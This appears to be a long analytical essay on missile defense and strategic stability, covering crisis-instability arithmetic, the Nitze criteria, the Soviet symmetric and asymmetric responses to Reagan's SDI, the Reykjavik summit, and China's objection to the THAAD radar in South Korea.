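Suppose two rival states each have 300 warheads, 25 perfect interceptors and the ability to destroy 90 percent of the other's weapons in a first strike. In a crisis, each leader can expect 5 warheads to arrive after striking first and up to 275 after waiting. Each knows that the other faces the same choice, so a leader who does not want a war might start one for fear that the other is about to. Analysts call this crisis instability. Glaser and Fetter stressed that it arises only if both countries could gain by going first. A small state with ten missiles cannot disarm the United States, so an American shield against it does not create this mutual fear.

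It is less clear that the shields are to blame. Without them, a country would be hit by 30 warheads if it struck first and 300 if it waited. With them, it would be hit by 5 or 275. Striking first spares it 270 warheads in both cases, although with the shields it is hit by a fifty-fifth as many warheads as if it had waited, rather than a tenth.

So the claim that a partial shield is worse than none needs another assumption, either that the first few warheads do most of the harm or that a leader would accept some level of damage. Both seem reasonable. Fetter noted that increasing a very large attack by a third would raise deaths by only 5 to 12 percent. A leader would therefore see little difference between 275 and 300 warheads, but a large difference between 5 and 30.

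The danger is greatest when shields are of middling strength. If each country could stop 100 warheads, a country that struck first would be hit by none, while one that waited would be hit by 200. If each could stop all 300, neither would have a reason to strike first. Reagan hoped for a world of nearly complete defenses, so analysts asked whether the two countries could get there without passing through a dangerous period.

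Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, studied this question at RAND. In *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, Kent and DeValk (1986) found that the transition could be safe if both countries kept their existing missiles and added defenses that could survive an attack. A safe transition was less likely if the defenses were vulnerable, or if both sides kept adding weapons able to destroy silos without protecting their own. Kent and Thaler (1990) were more pessimistic in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluding that nationwide defenses generally erode first-strike stability when they compete with the other side's missiles, and that the first phase of the planned American deployment seemed large enough to do so. They also thought that any move to a world dominated by defenses would depend on both sides keeping effective bombers, which missile defenses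 cannot stop.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The hopeful one depends on both countries keeping their weapons safe from attack, in which case a shield has little effect until it is very large. A partial shield is most dangerous when both countries' weapons are easy to destroy on the ground.

A rival's planners also have to allow for the shield growing later, which is why the ABM Treaty restricted radars. Fetter estimated that about a dozen large rockets could put 1,000 small interceptors into orbit. A state that can tolerate *I* = 25 today may already be preparing for *I* = 250. Glaser and Fetter suggested letting the rival keep a larger force, or the ability to expand its force about as fast as the defense could grow.

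### The Nitze criteria

By 1985, Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, was advising President Reagan and his secretary of state on arms control. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that he spoke to the World Affairs Council in Philadelphia on February 20 of that year. In the speech he set conditions for deploying any defense that came out of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

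Time reported two of Nitze's conditions for a missile defense. It had to be survivable, because otherwise it would be a tempting target for a first strike. It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that adding to the defense had to cost less than adding enough offensive weapons to beat it. Otherwise the defense would set off the kind of arms race that McNamara had predicted. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of Nitze's biography, adds a third condition, that the defense had to work. Reagan made the cost test official policy in May 1985, in the directive *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*.

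Survivability matters because a defense that is easy to destroy gives the other side a reason to shoot early. If the 25 interceptors in the example depended on one radar, a state that destroyed the radar could land 30 warheads instead of 5. The problem is worse in space because interceptors in orbit, as Fetter noted, would also be highly capable weapons against satellites, including those that warn of attack and carry orders.

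The cost test discourages a wasteful arms race, but a defense could pass it and still be the kind that rivals fear most. Suppose a rival's warhead costs $10 million in a vulnerable silo and $20 million on a hidden submarine. If the defender's first strike would destroy nine in ten of the silos, the rival has to spend $100 million on silo-based warheads to land one more, or $20 million on submarine-based ones. A defense that cost $50 million for each warhead it stopped would pass the test against the silos and fail against the submarines. The defender could therefore pass more easily by improving its own first-strike weapons.

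People who wanted to deploy SDI disliked the criteria for other reasons. Daniel Graham, a retired general who lobbied for missile defense, said they "were put in to kill" the program. General William Burns, who had worked for Nitze, replied that they were meant to kill only an early, imprudent deployment. In *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy*, Fred Ikle told Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that the criteria were "unjustifiably difficult" because they tested a defense against countermeasures that Americans had only imagined. But according to another memorandum from the period, published by the State Department, the criteria shielded the administration from the charge that SDI was destabilizing.

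Analysts disagreed about whether any missile defense could cost less than the attack needed to overwhelm it. A Pentagon study that Kent led in the 1960s, described in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense*, had found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any system for limiting damage by enlarging its attack, and for less than the system cost. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) argued that this was no longer true. Glaser and Fetter thought the comparison mattered much less against small states, which the United States could outspend by ten to one or more.

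### Arguments for partial defenses

A missile defense may deter an attacker even if it works poorly, because the attacker cannot predict which warheads will get through. A first strike has to destroy nearly all of the victim's weapons, so the attacker would have to use more warheads and would still be less sure of the result. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued that cautious military planners overestimate an opponent's forces, so a defense would make the Soviets more careful in a crisis.

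This is a good argument for a shield that protects the victim's weapons. But planners who might have to retaliate are cautious too, and they will overestimate the attacker's shield. Glaser and Fetter expected Russia to do this, and to lose confidence in its forces even if the American defense was ineffective. If only one country has a shield, and it is also better at destroying missiles on the ground, uncertainty about the shield is likely to alarm its rival more than it restrains anyone.

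Critics of the calculation can also object that no sane leader would start a nuclear war because a computer predicted that only 5 warheads would arrive. Even 5 would be a catastrophe, and if a defense that had never faced a real attack did worse than predicted, the leader could lose 30 cities. Glaser and Fetter themselves argued that American leaders would trust a limited shield too little to take greater risks in a regional war.

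I find no way around this objection in peacetime.

Deterrence is weaker in a crisis, because a leader who believes that war is coming anyway compares being hit by 5 warheads with being hit by 275, not with zero. The rival also cannot count on the shield's owner to weigh this sensibly. *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability* (Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, 2026) summarizes expert discussions of smaller attacks. A defense able to stop a few missiles might dissuade a country from launching only a few. But it might also make a limited strike more attractive, because the country could show its resolve and expect milder retaliation, since the shield would stop most of its missiles. The experts thought a defense could be stabilizing only if it had predictable limits.

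In the same example, an area defense of 25 interceptors over the rival's cities cuts the state's retaliation from 30 warheads to 5. If the state instead had a point defense of 25 interceptors around its own silos, and each saved one warhead, its retaliation would rise from 30 to 55 without changing the rival's ability to retaliate.

Fetter calculated that if Russia fired one warhead at each of 500 American Minuteman silos, about 110 missiles would survive and be able to launch. If a point defense stopped half of the warheads, the same formula gives about 270. The benefit depends on the interceptors being unable to protect much else. But a long-range interceptor beside a silo may also cover cities, and large radars can help defend either.

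A defense that can stop 25 warheads would stop all ten missiles of a small state, but it would hardly affect a country with 1,000 warheads that can survive a first strike. Kent and Thaler thought some level of defense might handle small or accidental attacks without undermining first-strike stability. Glaser and Fetter added that a defense against a small arsenal does not need to be nearly perfect, because stopping even one or two warheads could save a great many lives. *Shield and Sword* (2025) reports that some promoters also hope defenses will discourage countries from building missiles at all.

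Glaser and Fetter drew on work by Thomas Schelling and Robert Powell about limited nuclear threats to describe how a shield might also help deter a small state. North Korea might fire one missile to force the United States out of a war in Korea, betting that fear of further missiles would keep Washington from retaliating. A shield would make that bet less likely to succeed. They thought the benefit would be small, because they did not expect such states to have long-range missiles that could survive an American attack.

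Accidental attacks are harder for a partial defense to handle. A single Russian submarine carried 48 to 200 warheads, and a Russian government that wrongly believed it was under attack would probably launch thousands. A shield large enough to stop a whole submarine's warheads would be the system in Fetter's table, which also threatens a rival's ability to retaliate. Glaser and Fetter preferred helping Russia improve its warning systems, or fitting missiles with devices that could destroy them after a mistaken launch.

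Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton reject the goal of balance behind most of these calculations. In *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, they argue that China and Russia do not want balance and are expanding their forces whatever the United States does, so the United States should seek superiority. If they are right, a shield is responsible for less of the arms race than critics say. The incentives in a crisis stay the same, however, because even an ambitious rival has to worry about losing its ability to retaliate.

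Geography offers a partial solution for defense against small states. Glaser and Fetter favored interceptors that destroy a missile while its engines are still burning, which must be within several hundred kilometers of the launch site. Ships in the Sea of Japan could stop a North Korean missile this way but could not reach one launched from deep inside Russia or China. For those two countries *I* would be zero, though Glaser and Fetter expected Russia to worry that the United States would go on to build more defenses.

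## How the Soviet Union responded to the Strategic Defense Initiative

In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* on March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." He wanted far more than a partial shield, and he warned that it might not be ready before the end of the century. His administration set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in early 1984 as a research program. Gerold Yonas, its first chief scientist, had helped draw up a five-year, $25 billion plan. Yonas recalls in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that the ideas included lasers and particle beams in orbit, and that all of them needed many advances in science and technology. The United States never built the shield that Soviet officials spent years responding to. By the end of the century, it had spent more than $60 billion on SDI and still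 had no working system, according to the Center for History and New Media.

### Why the Soviet accusation was plausible

Yuri Andropov replied in Pravda that the plan was a bid to disarm the Soviet Union. He assumed that the shield would back up an American first strike. According to Hartman (1983), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Andropov added that the ABM Treaty had created an inseparable link between offensive and defensive weapons. Hartman, the American ambassador, noticed that Andropov did not repeat a charge by the Soviet news agency TASS that the plan would violate the treaty.

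The best evidence on what Soviet officials did next comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to reconstruct the Soviet response. The papers contain more about the weapons industry than about the military, and historians have had no access to the General Staff's archives, as Savranskaya and Blanton note in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*.

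Podvig points out that American intelligence agencies judged Soviet missile defenses by the same logic as Andropov. In a 1983 estimate, they thought the Soviets would probably have little confidence in their defenses against a full-scale American attack but would see considerable value in them against a weakened American retaliation. Soviet planners could apply the same reasoning to American defenses.

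The United States was also improving the weapons it would need for a first strike. Moscow thought new American strategic missiles would greatly increase U.S. counterforce power. In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet leaders feared these missiles would kill them before they could order retaliation. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, later described the missiles as "a gun pressed to our temple." According to Savranskaya and Blanton, American specialists thought the Pershing II lacked the range and accuracy for such an attack, but the Soviets never believed them.

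Some Soviet officials feared that SDI's lasers could themselves be used as offensive weapons. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have paid too little attention to this fear. A laser in orbit that could destroy a rising missile might also strike targets on the ground, with almost no warning. Gorbachev told Reagan in a June 1985 letter that it made no difference whether a disarming first strike used ballistic missiles or lasers, except that lasers could carry it out almost instantly. He added that no country could rely on assurances of good intentions, because states judge a weapon by its capabilities.

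Americans had reached similar conclusions. In 1985 two analysts at a defense think tank, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that a laser system powerful enough for missile defense could set a city on fire in minutes. The State Department asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the committee's physicists reported in 1986 that such weapons were feasible but much less useful than nuclear missiles. Lasers would be inefficient at starting fires and ineffective against missile silos, and the more likely targets were "soft" ones such as aircraft and submarines in port. This was only partly reassuring, because an attacker would want to destroy bombers on the ground and submarines in port first. But the United States could already attack them with missiles, so lasers would mainly have shortened the warning time.

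### Skeptical scientists and an eager industry

The Soviet Union's angry public reaction did not at first lead to new weapons. Podvig found that the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet arms production, scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none of them about Reagan's plan. In August the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but both steps continued earlier campaigns.

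The commission asked a group of scientists, soldiers and industry officials to assess the new technologies. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who later advised Gorbachev, chaired the group. It concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet experience supported this view, because Terra-3, a large program to shoot down warheads with lasers, had ended in failure in 1978.

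Velikhov's report did not settle the matter, partly because it also recommended more research, and industry could use that recommendation to ask for money. Gorbachev also heard much more frightening assessments. According to Yonas, military advisers told Gorbachev before his 1986 summit with Reagan that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defenses, and that full-scale development of several kinds of beam weapon would probably come in the late 1990s. Velikhov recalled that Soviet negotiators and military experts expected American weapons in space by 1990. Yonas, who knew how little SDI had achieved, suspects that competition for funding and perhaps American disinformation led to these claims.

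On July 15, 1985, the party leadership and the government approved two large programs that amounted to a Soviet version of SDI. The programs had to produce the technology for a layered missile defense by 1995, in case the country decided to build one. Podvig calls this the symmetric response.

The Ministry of Radio Industry ran D-20, which covered ground-based defenses and centered on the A-135, a new missile defense for Moscow, and two successors that would protect larger areas. D-20 also included point defenses for missile silos. One of them, Sambo, would apparently have thrown metal rods into the path of a warhead just above its target. Intercepting a warhead so late is easier, but the silo still has to withstand a nuclear explosion nearby.

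The Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft, ran the SK-1000 program. The program covered the Skif orbiting laser, Kaskad orbiting interceptors, Kamin space mines and the Naryad-V ground-launched anti-satellite weapon. It also funded research on weapons that could strike the ground from space, the kind Moscow accused the Americans of developing.

Much of this work began before SDI. Skif and Kaskad dated from 1976, and the government had approved the A-135 in 1978. SK-1000 even included the Mir space station, the Soviet space shuttle and nearly every satellite program in the country, probably because the ministry expected an anti-SDI label to protect their funding. M.I. Gerasev, a Soviet specialist on the United States, later said that "zealots" had welcomed SDI and rushed to propose projects, expecting a lot of money.

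Some Soviet political and military leaders worried that missile defenses would be destabilizing, but they had no alternative to offer, and the defense industry did not normally consider such questions when choosing projects. The Americans were also debating whether to stop observing the limits in SALT II, the unratified 1979 treaty on offensive weapons, so arms control seemed to be collapsing anyway.

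### The dispute over one word at Reykjavik

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000. The plan came from the General Staff, which had begun work on it in the spring of 1985. Savranskaya and Blanton write that the officers who drafted it meant to get rid of Western nuclear weapons in Europe while keeping the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev took abolition more seriously than they did. That October he met Reagan in Reykjavik, and the two nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons.

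The U.S. Department of State's *Cold War* (1986) contains the American record of Reagan and Gorbachev's last session. Both sides were willing to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to halve their strategic weapons in the first five. The Soviets wanted to eliminate all remaining strategic weapons in the second five years, while the Americans proposed eliminating ballistic missiles. Reagan said he would be fine with eliminating all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered that they could do that.

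Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on SDI. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing of space-based defenses to laboratories for ten years. Reagan would agree only to limit research, development and testing to what the ABM Treaty permitted, and the two governments disagreed about what it permitted. He also wanted both countries to be free to deploy defenses after the ten years.

Reagan asked why anyone should fear a missile defense once the missiles were gone. He wanted it as insurance in case a madman later built nuclear weapons, and he offered to share it. Gorbachev did not believe the offer, remarking that the Americans would not even share milking machines, according to the National Security Archive (2006). He was also concerned about the years before the last missile was gone, saying that if he agreed to start disarming while the Americans tested weapons in space, people at home would call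 him a "durak," or fool.

Gorbachev's concern was sound, because any shield would have become more threatening as the two countries eliminated their missiles. Reagan's best answer was that he could not deploy one during the ten years of disarmament. But ten years of testing in space would have left the United States much closer to having a shield, just when the Soviets had no missiles left and would need time to rebuild them.

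Before the summit, Secretary of State George Shultz had looked for a compromise, advising Reagan to give the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" on SDI and let them think they had won the overcoat. Yonas believes that a limit to laboratory work would have done SDI very little harm, because its scientists had plenty to work on there and the word "laboratory" was open to interpretation. Reagan refused the limit. He had promised Americans that he would not give up SDI, and he said his allies on the right were already attacking him. The meeting ended without an agreement.

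Two days later, the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Plan Stirs Soviet Fears of U.S. Arms Superiority* pointed out that Moscow had ridiculed the system as ineffective and easy to outflank. Gorbachev was still willing to give up a lot to stop it. Podvig (2013) explains that the Soviet defense industry was telling him he could not reduce nuclear forces while SDI continued. An agreement limiting SDI would have removed that objection and helped him restrain his own weapons builders. Reagan saw a simpler motive, complaining in the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the Soviets had tied every area of nuclear arms control into a package focused on "killing" SDI.

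On October 30, Gorbachev and the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, discussed a softer position that would allow testing in the air and at ground ranges but not in space. In the last minutes at Reykjavik, Gorbachev had said he would sign if they could agree to ban research in space, and he still wanted that ban. The National Security Archive therefore probably overstates the change when it concludes that he had largely accepted Reagan's terms by October 30.

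### The launch of Skif-DM

Skif, the orbiting laser, best illustrates the change in Soviet priorities. By 1984 the program had produced no hardware, mainly because it had no laser suitable for space. The ministry ordered a demonstration craft with a different laser, and the July 1985 decision then required a launch as early as 1986. Engineers could meet that date only with a mockup, the 37-meter Skif-DM, which would fly on the first Energiya, a giant new rocket. A success would have shown that Soviet industry could build complex military systems in space.

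The launch slipped to 1987, and engineers used the time to add equipment. Skif-DM now carried a radar, a low-power laser for aiming and a set of targets to release and track. It would also have tested an exhaust system meant to keep a gas laser from pushing the spacecraft off course when it fired. These experiments became an embarrassment after Reykjavik, because Gorbachev was asking the Americans not to test weapons in space. In February 1987 officials canceled everything that resembled a weapons test.

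Gorbachev visited the launch site that May. According to Yonas, Gorbachev told the exhausted crew there would be no launch, then changed his mind after an evening briefing by Oleg Baklanov, a leader of the defense industry. Skif-DM lifted off on May 15. The rocket worked, but because of an error in its guidance system, the spacecraft was facing the wrong way when it fired its own engines, and it fell into the Pacific. Podvig thinks this failure probably saved Moscow from a diplomatic setback. By September all work on the next Skif had stopped, and there is no sign that the laser and particle-beam projects in SK-1000 continued after 1987.

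Yonas suspects that Gorbachev had this launch in mind at Reykjavik and feared it more than any American test, but he admits that he is guessing. His guess is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's decision to let the rocket fly, although by then it carried little more than dead weight.

### How to defeat a shield cheaply

On October 14, 1986, two days after the summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American shield. This led to two programs that the leadership approved in the summer of 1987. Protivodeystviye, or "Counteraction," covered improvements to Soviet missiles, and Kontseptsiya-R covered attacks on American satellites. Podvig calls them the asymmetric response, because they countered SDI with cheaper means of a different kind. (A rival that cannot steal an AI company's weights has reason to look for similar bargains.)

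Several of the measures protected missiles during the first few minutes of flight, while their engines were burning. A defense gains the most by hitting a missile then, because the hot exhaust is easy to see and one hit destroys all the warheads on board. Faster-burning engines would give the defense less time and would burn out lower in the atmosphere, out of reach of some weapons. Soviet engineers studied the lowest altitudes at which rocket interceptors, X-ray lasers and chemical lasers could hit a missile. They also planned to spin the missiles, so that a laser could not keep heating one spot, and to cover them with heat-absorbing material.

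A more ambitious design was the modular missile. A normal missile has one second stage, but this one would have had five to ten, each flying separately. Within minutes of launch, the defense would have faced many targets instead of one. The Soviets estimated that the change would not greatly reduce the weight a missile could carry.

Other measures were meant to protect the warheads after they separated from the missile. Besides decoys, the plans included warheads that were harder to detect and warheads that could maneuver, making their path harder for an interceptor to predict. The Albatros project would have put the warhead on a glider that spent most of its flight within the atmosphere, below the high arc of an ordinary warhead. Early-warning radars can see warheads on that arc from far away, and space-based interceptors are designed to attack them there.

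Soviet planners also wanted more of their missiles to survive a first strike. They considered moving missiles among many shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter. Another idea was to build silos 500 to 1,000 meters apart instead of the usual 6 to 10 kilometers, because the first explosions over such a field might destroy the warheads arriving behind them. Both ideas closely resembled American plans for the MX missile.

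Attacking the shield's satellites was perhaps the most direct way to counter it. Satellites follow predictable paths, and an attacker can choose when to strike. The Soviet Union already had a ground-launched interceptor and was developing a better one, IS-MU. Another system, Naryad-V, would have used ordinary silo-based missiles to reach satellites at almost any altitude in 30 minutes to 7 hours. At one point officials discussed deploying as many as 100.

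By Podvig's account, the main projects of both kinds got this far:

| Project | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Defense of Moscow from the ground | Entered trial service in December 1989 |
| Skif | Laser in orbit to attack satellites | One mockup, lost in May 1987 |
| Kaskad and Kamin | Interceptors and mines in orbit | Still alive in early 1990, probably ended soon after |
| Kontakt | Anti-satellite missile fired from a fighter aircraft | Interceptor never flew |
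| Modular missile | Many targets soon after launch | Detailed study only |
| Albatros | Gliding warhead | Two test flights in 1990 |
| IS-MU | Anti-satellite interceptor launched from the ground | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptor on silo-based missiles | One suborbital test in November 1990 |

None of the missile measures in Protivodeystviye entered service. They were contingency plans in case the United States left the ABM Treaty or the two countries failed to agree on reductions. Soviet forces were also already replacing their missiles, and new features would have had to wait for the generation due in the mid-1990s. An American missile defense system was at least as far away, so the Soviets had time.

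The plans seemed cheap. In 2013 Podvig wrote that, by Soviet estimates, countermeasures would cost no more than 5 percent of the Soviet version of SDI. His longer study gives narrower figures, putting Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 percent of the cost of D-20 and less than 1 percent of the cost of SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 makes the countermeasures look especially cheap because SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space program, and the figures leave out the cost of changing the missiles. Still, most of the countermeasures used proven technology, and the Soviets could add them when they replaced their missiles, as they already planned to do. If the American shield had cost anything like its Soviet counterpart, it would have had great difficulty passing the cost test in the Nitze criteria.

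### Why Moscow stopped insisting on limits

Until early 1987, the Soviet Union refused to sign any arms agreement that did not also limit SDI. When the Politburo discussed the deadlocked Geneva talks on February 26, former foreign minister Andrei Gromyko suggested separating the SS-20, a Soviet medium-range missile, from the rest of the package, though he called this a step backward (*On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, 1987, notes published by the National Security Archive). Gorbachev soon agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles alone. He later also gave up the Oka, a new shorter-range missile (National Security Archive, 2019).

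Reagan and Gorbachev signed the resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. When Reagan said there that the United States intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev told him to go ahead. "I think you're wasting money," he said. "I don't think it will work."

Podvig credits the countermeasures with giving Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue a missile treaty without limits on SDI. That could explain why they signed one in December 1987, but not why Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the SDI dispute in February. The Defense Council, which set military policy, did not see the two countermeasure programs until July. Gorbachev did already know the argument that the shield would be easy to defeat. Soviet scientists had been making it for years, and in March 1986 he had asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" The physicist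 Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, repeated the argument in front of him in February 1987. Some historians give Sakharov most of the credit for the shift, though Westwick doubts that one speech could have changed Soviet policy.

The INF Treaty also appealed to Gorbachev whatever happened to SDI. He could not stop the Americans from researching a shield, but the treaty removed the Pershing II, the missile he thought most likely to be used to begin a first strike.

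In the separate talks on long-range missiles, the Soviets objected to SDI for longer than Podvig's account suggests. Westwick shows that they linked these talks to SDI until 1989, when the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped the link without the approval of the agencies that normally decided arms control policy. By then the Americans had reduced their commitment to SDI and turned from beam weapons to small rocket interceptors called "brilliant pebbles," which could not strike the ground. So Soviet leaders relaxed partly because the program had become less threatening.

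### Whether SDI helped end the Cold War

Some historians give SDI much of the credit for ending the Cold War. John Lewis Gaddis wrote that it "may well have pushed them over the edge." In the popular version of this argument, the Soviet Union either went bankrupt trying to match the program or gave in because it knew it could not. Velikhov called this argument "a kind of a historic injustice," and Roald Sagdeev, who had run the Soviet space research institute, called it "nonsense." Neither man was neutral, since both had told Gorbachev at the time that SDI was overrated.

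Podvig's evidence against the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union is strong. Few of the projects in the Soviet response were new, and most never got beyond research. The most expensive ones, including the Energiya rocket and Soviet space shuttle, which together cost 16.5 billion rubles over 18 years, began before Reagan's speech. Soviet officials did not discuss the efficiency of military spending much until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI.

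Podvig warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he mostly counted hardware and flight tests, which could miss expensive research. One Soviet general, Makhmut Gareev, said his country had spent tens of times more than the Americans on weapons of this sort. But the Soviets had already tested an X-ray laser in that field in the 1970s, before SDI began, so SDI cannot explain all of that spending.

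SDI may have pushed Gorbachev to negotiate. Before Reykjavik he told colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was "already at the limit of our possibilities." Podvig argues, however, that Gorbachev and his advisers worried mainly about the danger of a nuclear buildup and much less about its cost. He also notes that the Soviet Union returned to arms talks after its 1983 walkout without changing its main positions, and was prepared to postpone cuts until Washington reconsidered missile defense.

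In *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, Lazzari (2008) argues that SDI gave Gorbachev one more reason to settle, but that economic trouble, domestic politics and other Western policies would probably have led him to settle anyway. This seems to me the safest reading of Gorbachev's remarks, which show that he feared a new arms race but not that SDI was the main reason he wanted to end the existing one.

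SDI clearly made agreement harder at Reykjavik, but the two countries might not have abolished their nuclear weapons even without it. The National Security Archive's documents show that the American military opposed eliminating even ballistic missiles, and estimated that it would need to spend huge sums on conventional forces instead. A deal to halve strategic weapons was more realistic, and SDI probably delayed it.

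### The weapons that SDI helped to justify

SDI encouraged Soviet investment in missiles, although its supporters had hoped that even an uncertain defense would discourage it. Soviet designers offered new missiles as the answer to SDI, and some of them badly needed the work. The bureau that proposed the Albatros project was the only Soviet missile bureau with no intercontinental missile under development, and Podvig describes the project as the bureau's way to get one.

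Cheap countermeasures reassured Gorbachev that he could reduce nuclear forces without first stopping SDI, but they also gave the defense industry projects to defend. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to cancel the IS-MU anti-satellite weapon to strengthen its position in arms talks. Industry officials replied that the country would need the weapon to destroy SDI satellites, or could use it as a bargaining chip. The officials won, and IS-MU entered service in 1991, two years after Shevardnadze had stopped insisting on limits to SDI.

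Some of these projects outlived the Soviet Union. The missile half of Albatros led to the Topol-M, which Russia began deploying in 1997. Russia flew the gliding warhead again in February 2004 and presented it as an answer to a new American missile defense. One of the weapons Russia announced in 2018 descended from that warhead.

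## China's objection to the THAAD radar in South Korea

In July 2016 the United States announced that it would place a missile defense battery in South Korea to protect the country from North Korea. Chinese specialists worried that the battery's radar could help other interceptors defend the United States against the Chinese missiles that deter it. They did not claim that the battery itself could shoot down those missiles, and it could not. China treated the deployment as a threat to its nuclear deterrent and punished South Korea economically.

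### What THAAD is for

Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) stops missiles near the end of their flight, in the upper atmosphere or just above it. Its interceptors destroy a missile by hitting it and carry no explosives. The battery in South Korea has a radar, a control station and six truck-mounted launchers that together can hold 48 interceptors, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026).

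South Korea already had Patriot interceptors, but these reach only 20 to 35 kilometers, according to *Rockets' Red Glare* (Watts, 2018). *Missile defense and strategic stability* (Sankaran and Fearey, 2017) gives THAAD a range of about 200 kilometers and a ceiling of about 150. The difference began to matter in March 2014, when North Korea fired two Nodong missiles on unusually steep paths. They landed only about 650 kilometers away but climbed higher and came down faster than usual, which would have made them hard for Patriot to stop.

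The American commander in Korea proposed deploying THAAD there in June 2014. In July, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, asked South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, to refuse it. Park's government delayed, and in March 2015 her spokesman said there had been no American request, no consultation and no decision. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in January 2016 and launched a satellite in February, South Korea opened talks with the United States on deploying the system.

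One THAAD battery gives South Korea limited protection. North Korea may have had as many as 1,000 missiles, and THAAD cannot cover Seoul, which is too close to the border. The system can help defend targets farther south, such as American bases and the port of Pusan.

Chinese missiles bound for the United States are well beyond the reach of THAAD interceptors in South Korea. They fly over northeastern China and are already in space when they pass closest to South Korea. On Sankaran and Fearey's map, nearly all of their paths stay more than 800 kilometers from a battery near Seoul, four times the range of an interceptor.

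### How the radar might help American interceptors

The United States defends its own territory with a separate system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which had 44 interceptors when Watts wrote. They are meant to hit warheads in space, midway through the flight. Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a decoy balloon can keep pace with a warhead, and the defense has to tell them apart.

Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, explained the Chinese fear in RSIS's *South Korea's THAAD* (2016). THAAD's radar, the AN/TPY-2, might detect a Chinese missile releasing its warhead and decoys, which would give operators a much better chance of picking out the real warhead later. The radar could also supply targeting data to American interceptors sooner than other sensors could. Wu thought even tracking the missile's spent upper stage would help, because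 it flies along with the warhead at a similar speed.

Earlier warning would let the defense fire one interceptor, see whether it hit, and fire another only if it missed. If it has to fire three at once at each warhead, 44 interceptors are enough for about 15 warheads. If it can fire up to three one at a time, and each interceptor hits 54 percent of the time, it uses 1.67 per warhead on average, so 44 are enough for about 26 warheads. Recognizing decoys could save even more interceptors.

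The radar could also record what Chinese warheads and decoys look like during peacetime test flights. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, explained in *The Security Dilemma and THAAD Deployment in the ROK* (Li, 2016) that China usually fires its test missiles from east to west, partly to avoid alarming South Korea, so a radar there would be behind them. Designers try to make warheads and decoys look alike from the front, where they expect the defense to be, but they may differ consistently at the back. To hide these differences, China might have to fire its test missiles toward the East China Sea, which would alarm the South Koreans. Li called this a security dilemma.

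China's arsenal was small enough for such help to matter. Watts put it at 75 to 100 nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles. Wu added that China was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles, so very few might be usable after a surprise American attack. Even so, he expected the radar to leave China's deterrent "undermined, not neutralised."

### The dispute over the radar's range

Whether any of this could happen depends mostly on how far away the radar can detect a warhead. Published estimates run from about 480 to 3,000 kilometers, according to The Strategist's *The AN/TPY-2 radar and second-strike guarantees* (2017). Wu used 1,500 kilometers, from a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report, as China's worst case and assumed up to 3,000 kilometers for the larger upper stage. Sankaran, then at the University of Maryland, and Fearey, of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory,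 calculated the range themselves and got about half of Wu's figure.

| | Wu and Li | Sankaran and Fearey |
|---|---|---|
| Range against a warhead | Up to 1,500 km (Wu) | 800 km with generous assumptions, 600 km with realistic ones |
| How well the warhead reflects radar | Much better from behind than from the front (Li) | About 0.01 square meters, and 0.025 at most |
| Chinese missiles within range | Most of those aimed at the continental United States (Wu) | One path out of many, and only briefly |
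| Effect on China's deterrent | Serious but limited (Wu) | None that matters |

By Wu's account, a radar with a range of 1,500 kilometers would cover every missile that Chinese submarines fired at the United States from coastal waters. It would also cover land-based missiles aimed at the central and western United States, except those launched from western China. Turning the radar toward North Korea would make little difference. The radar would miss submarine missiles launched from the South China Sea and submarine missile tests, and it would detect the others slightly later.

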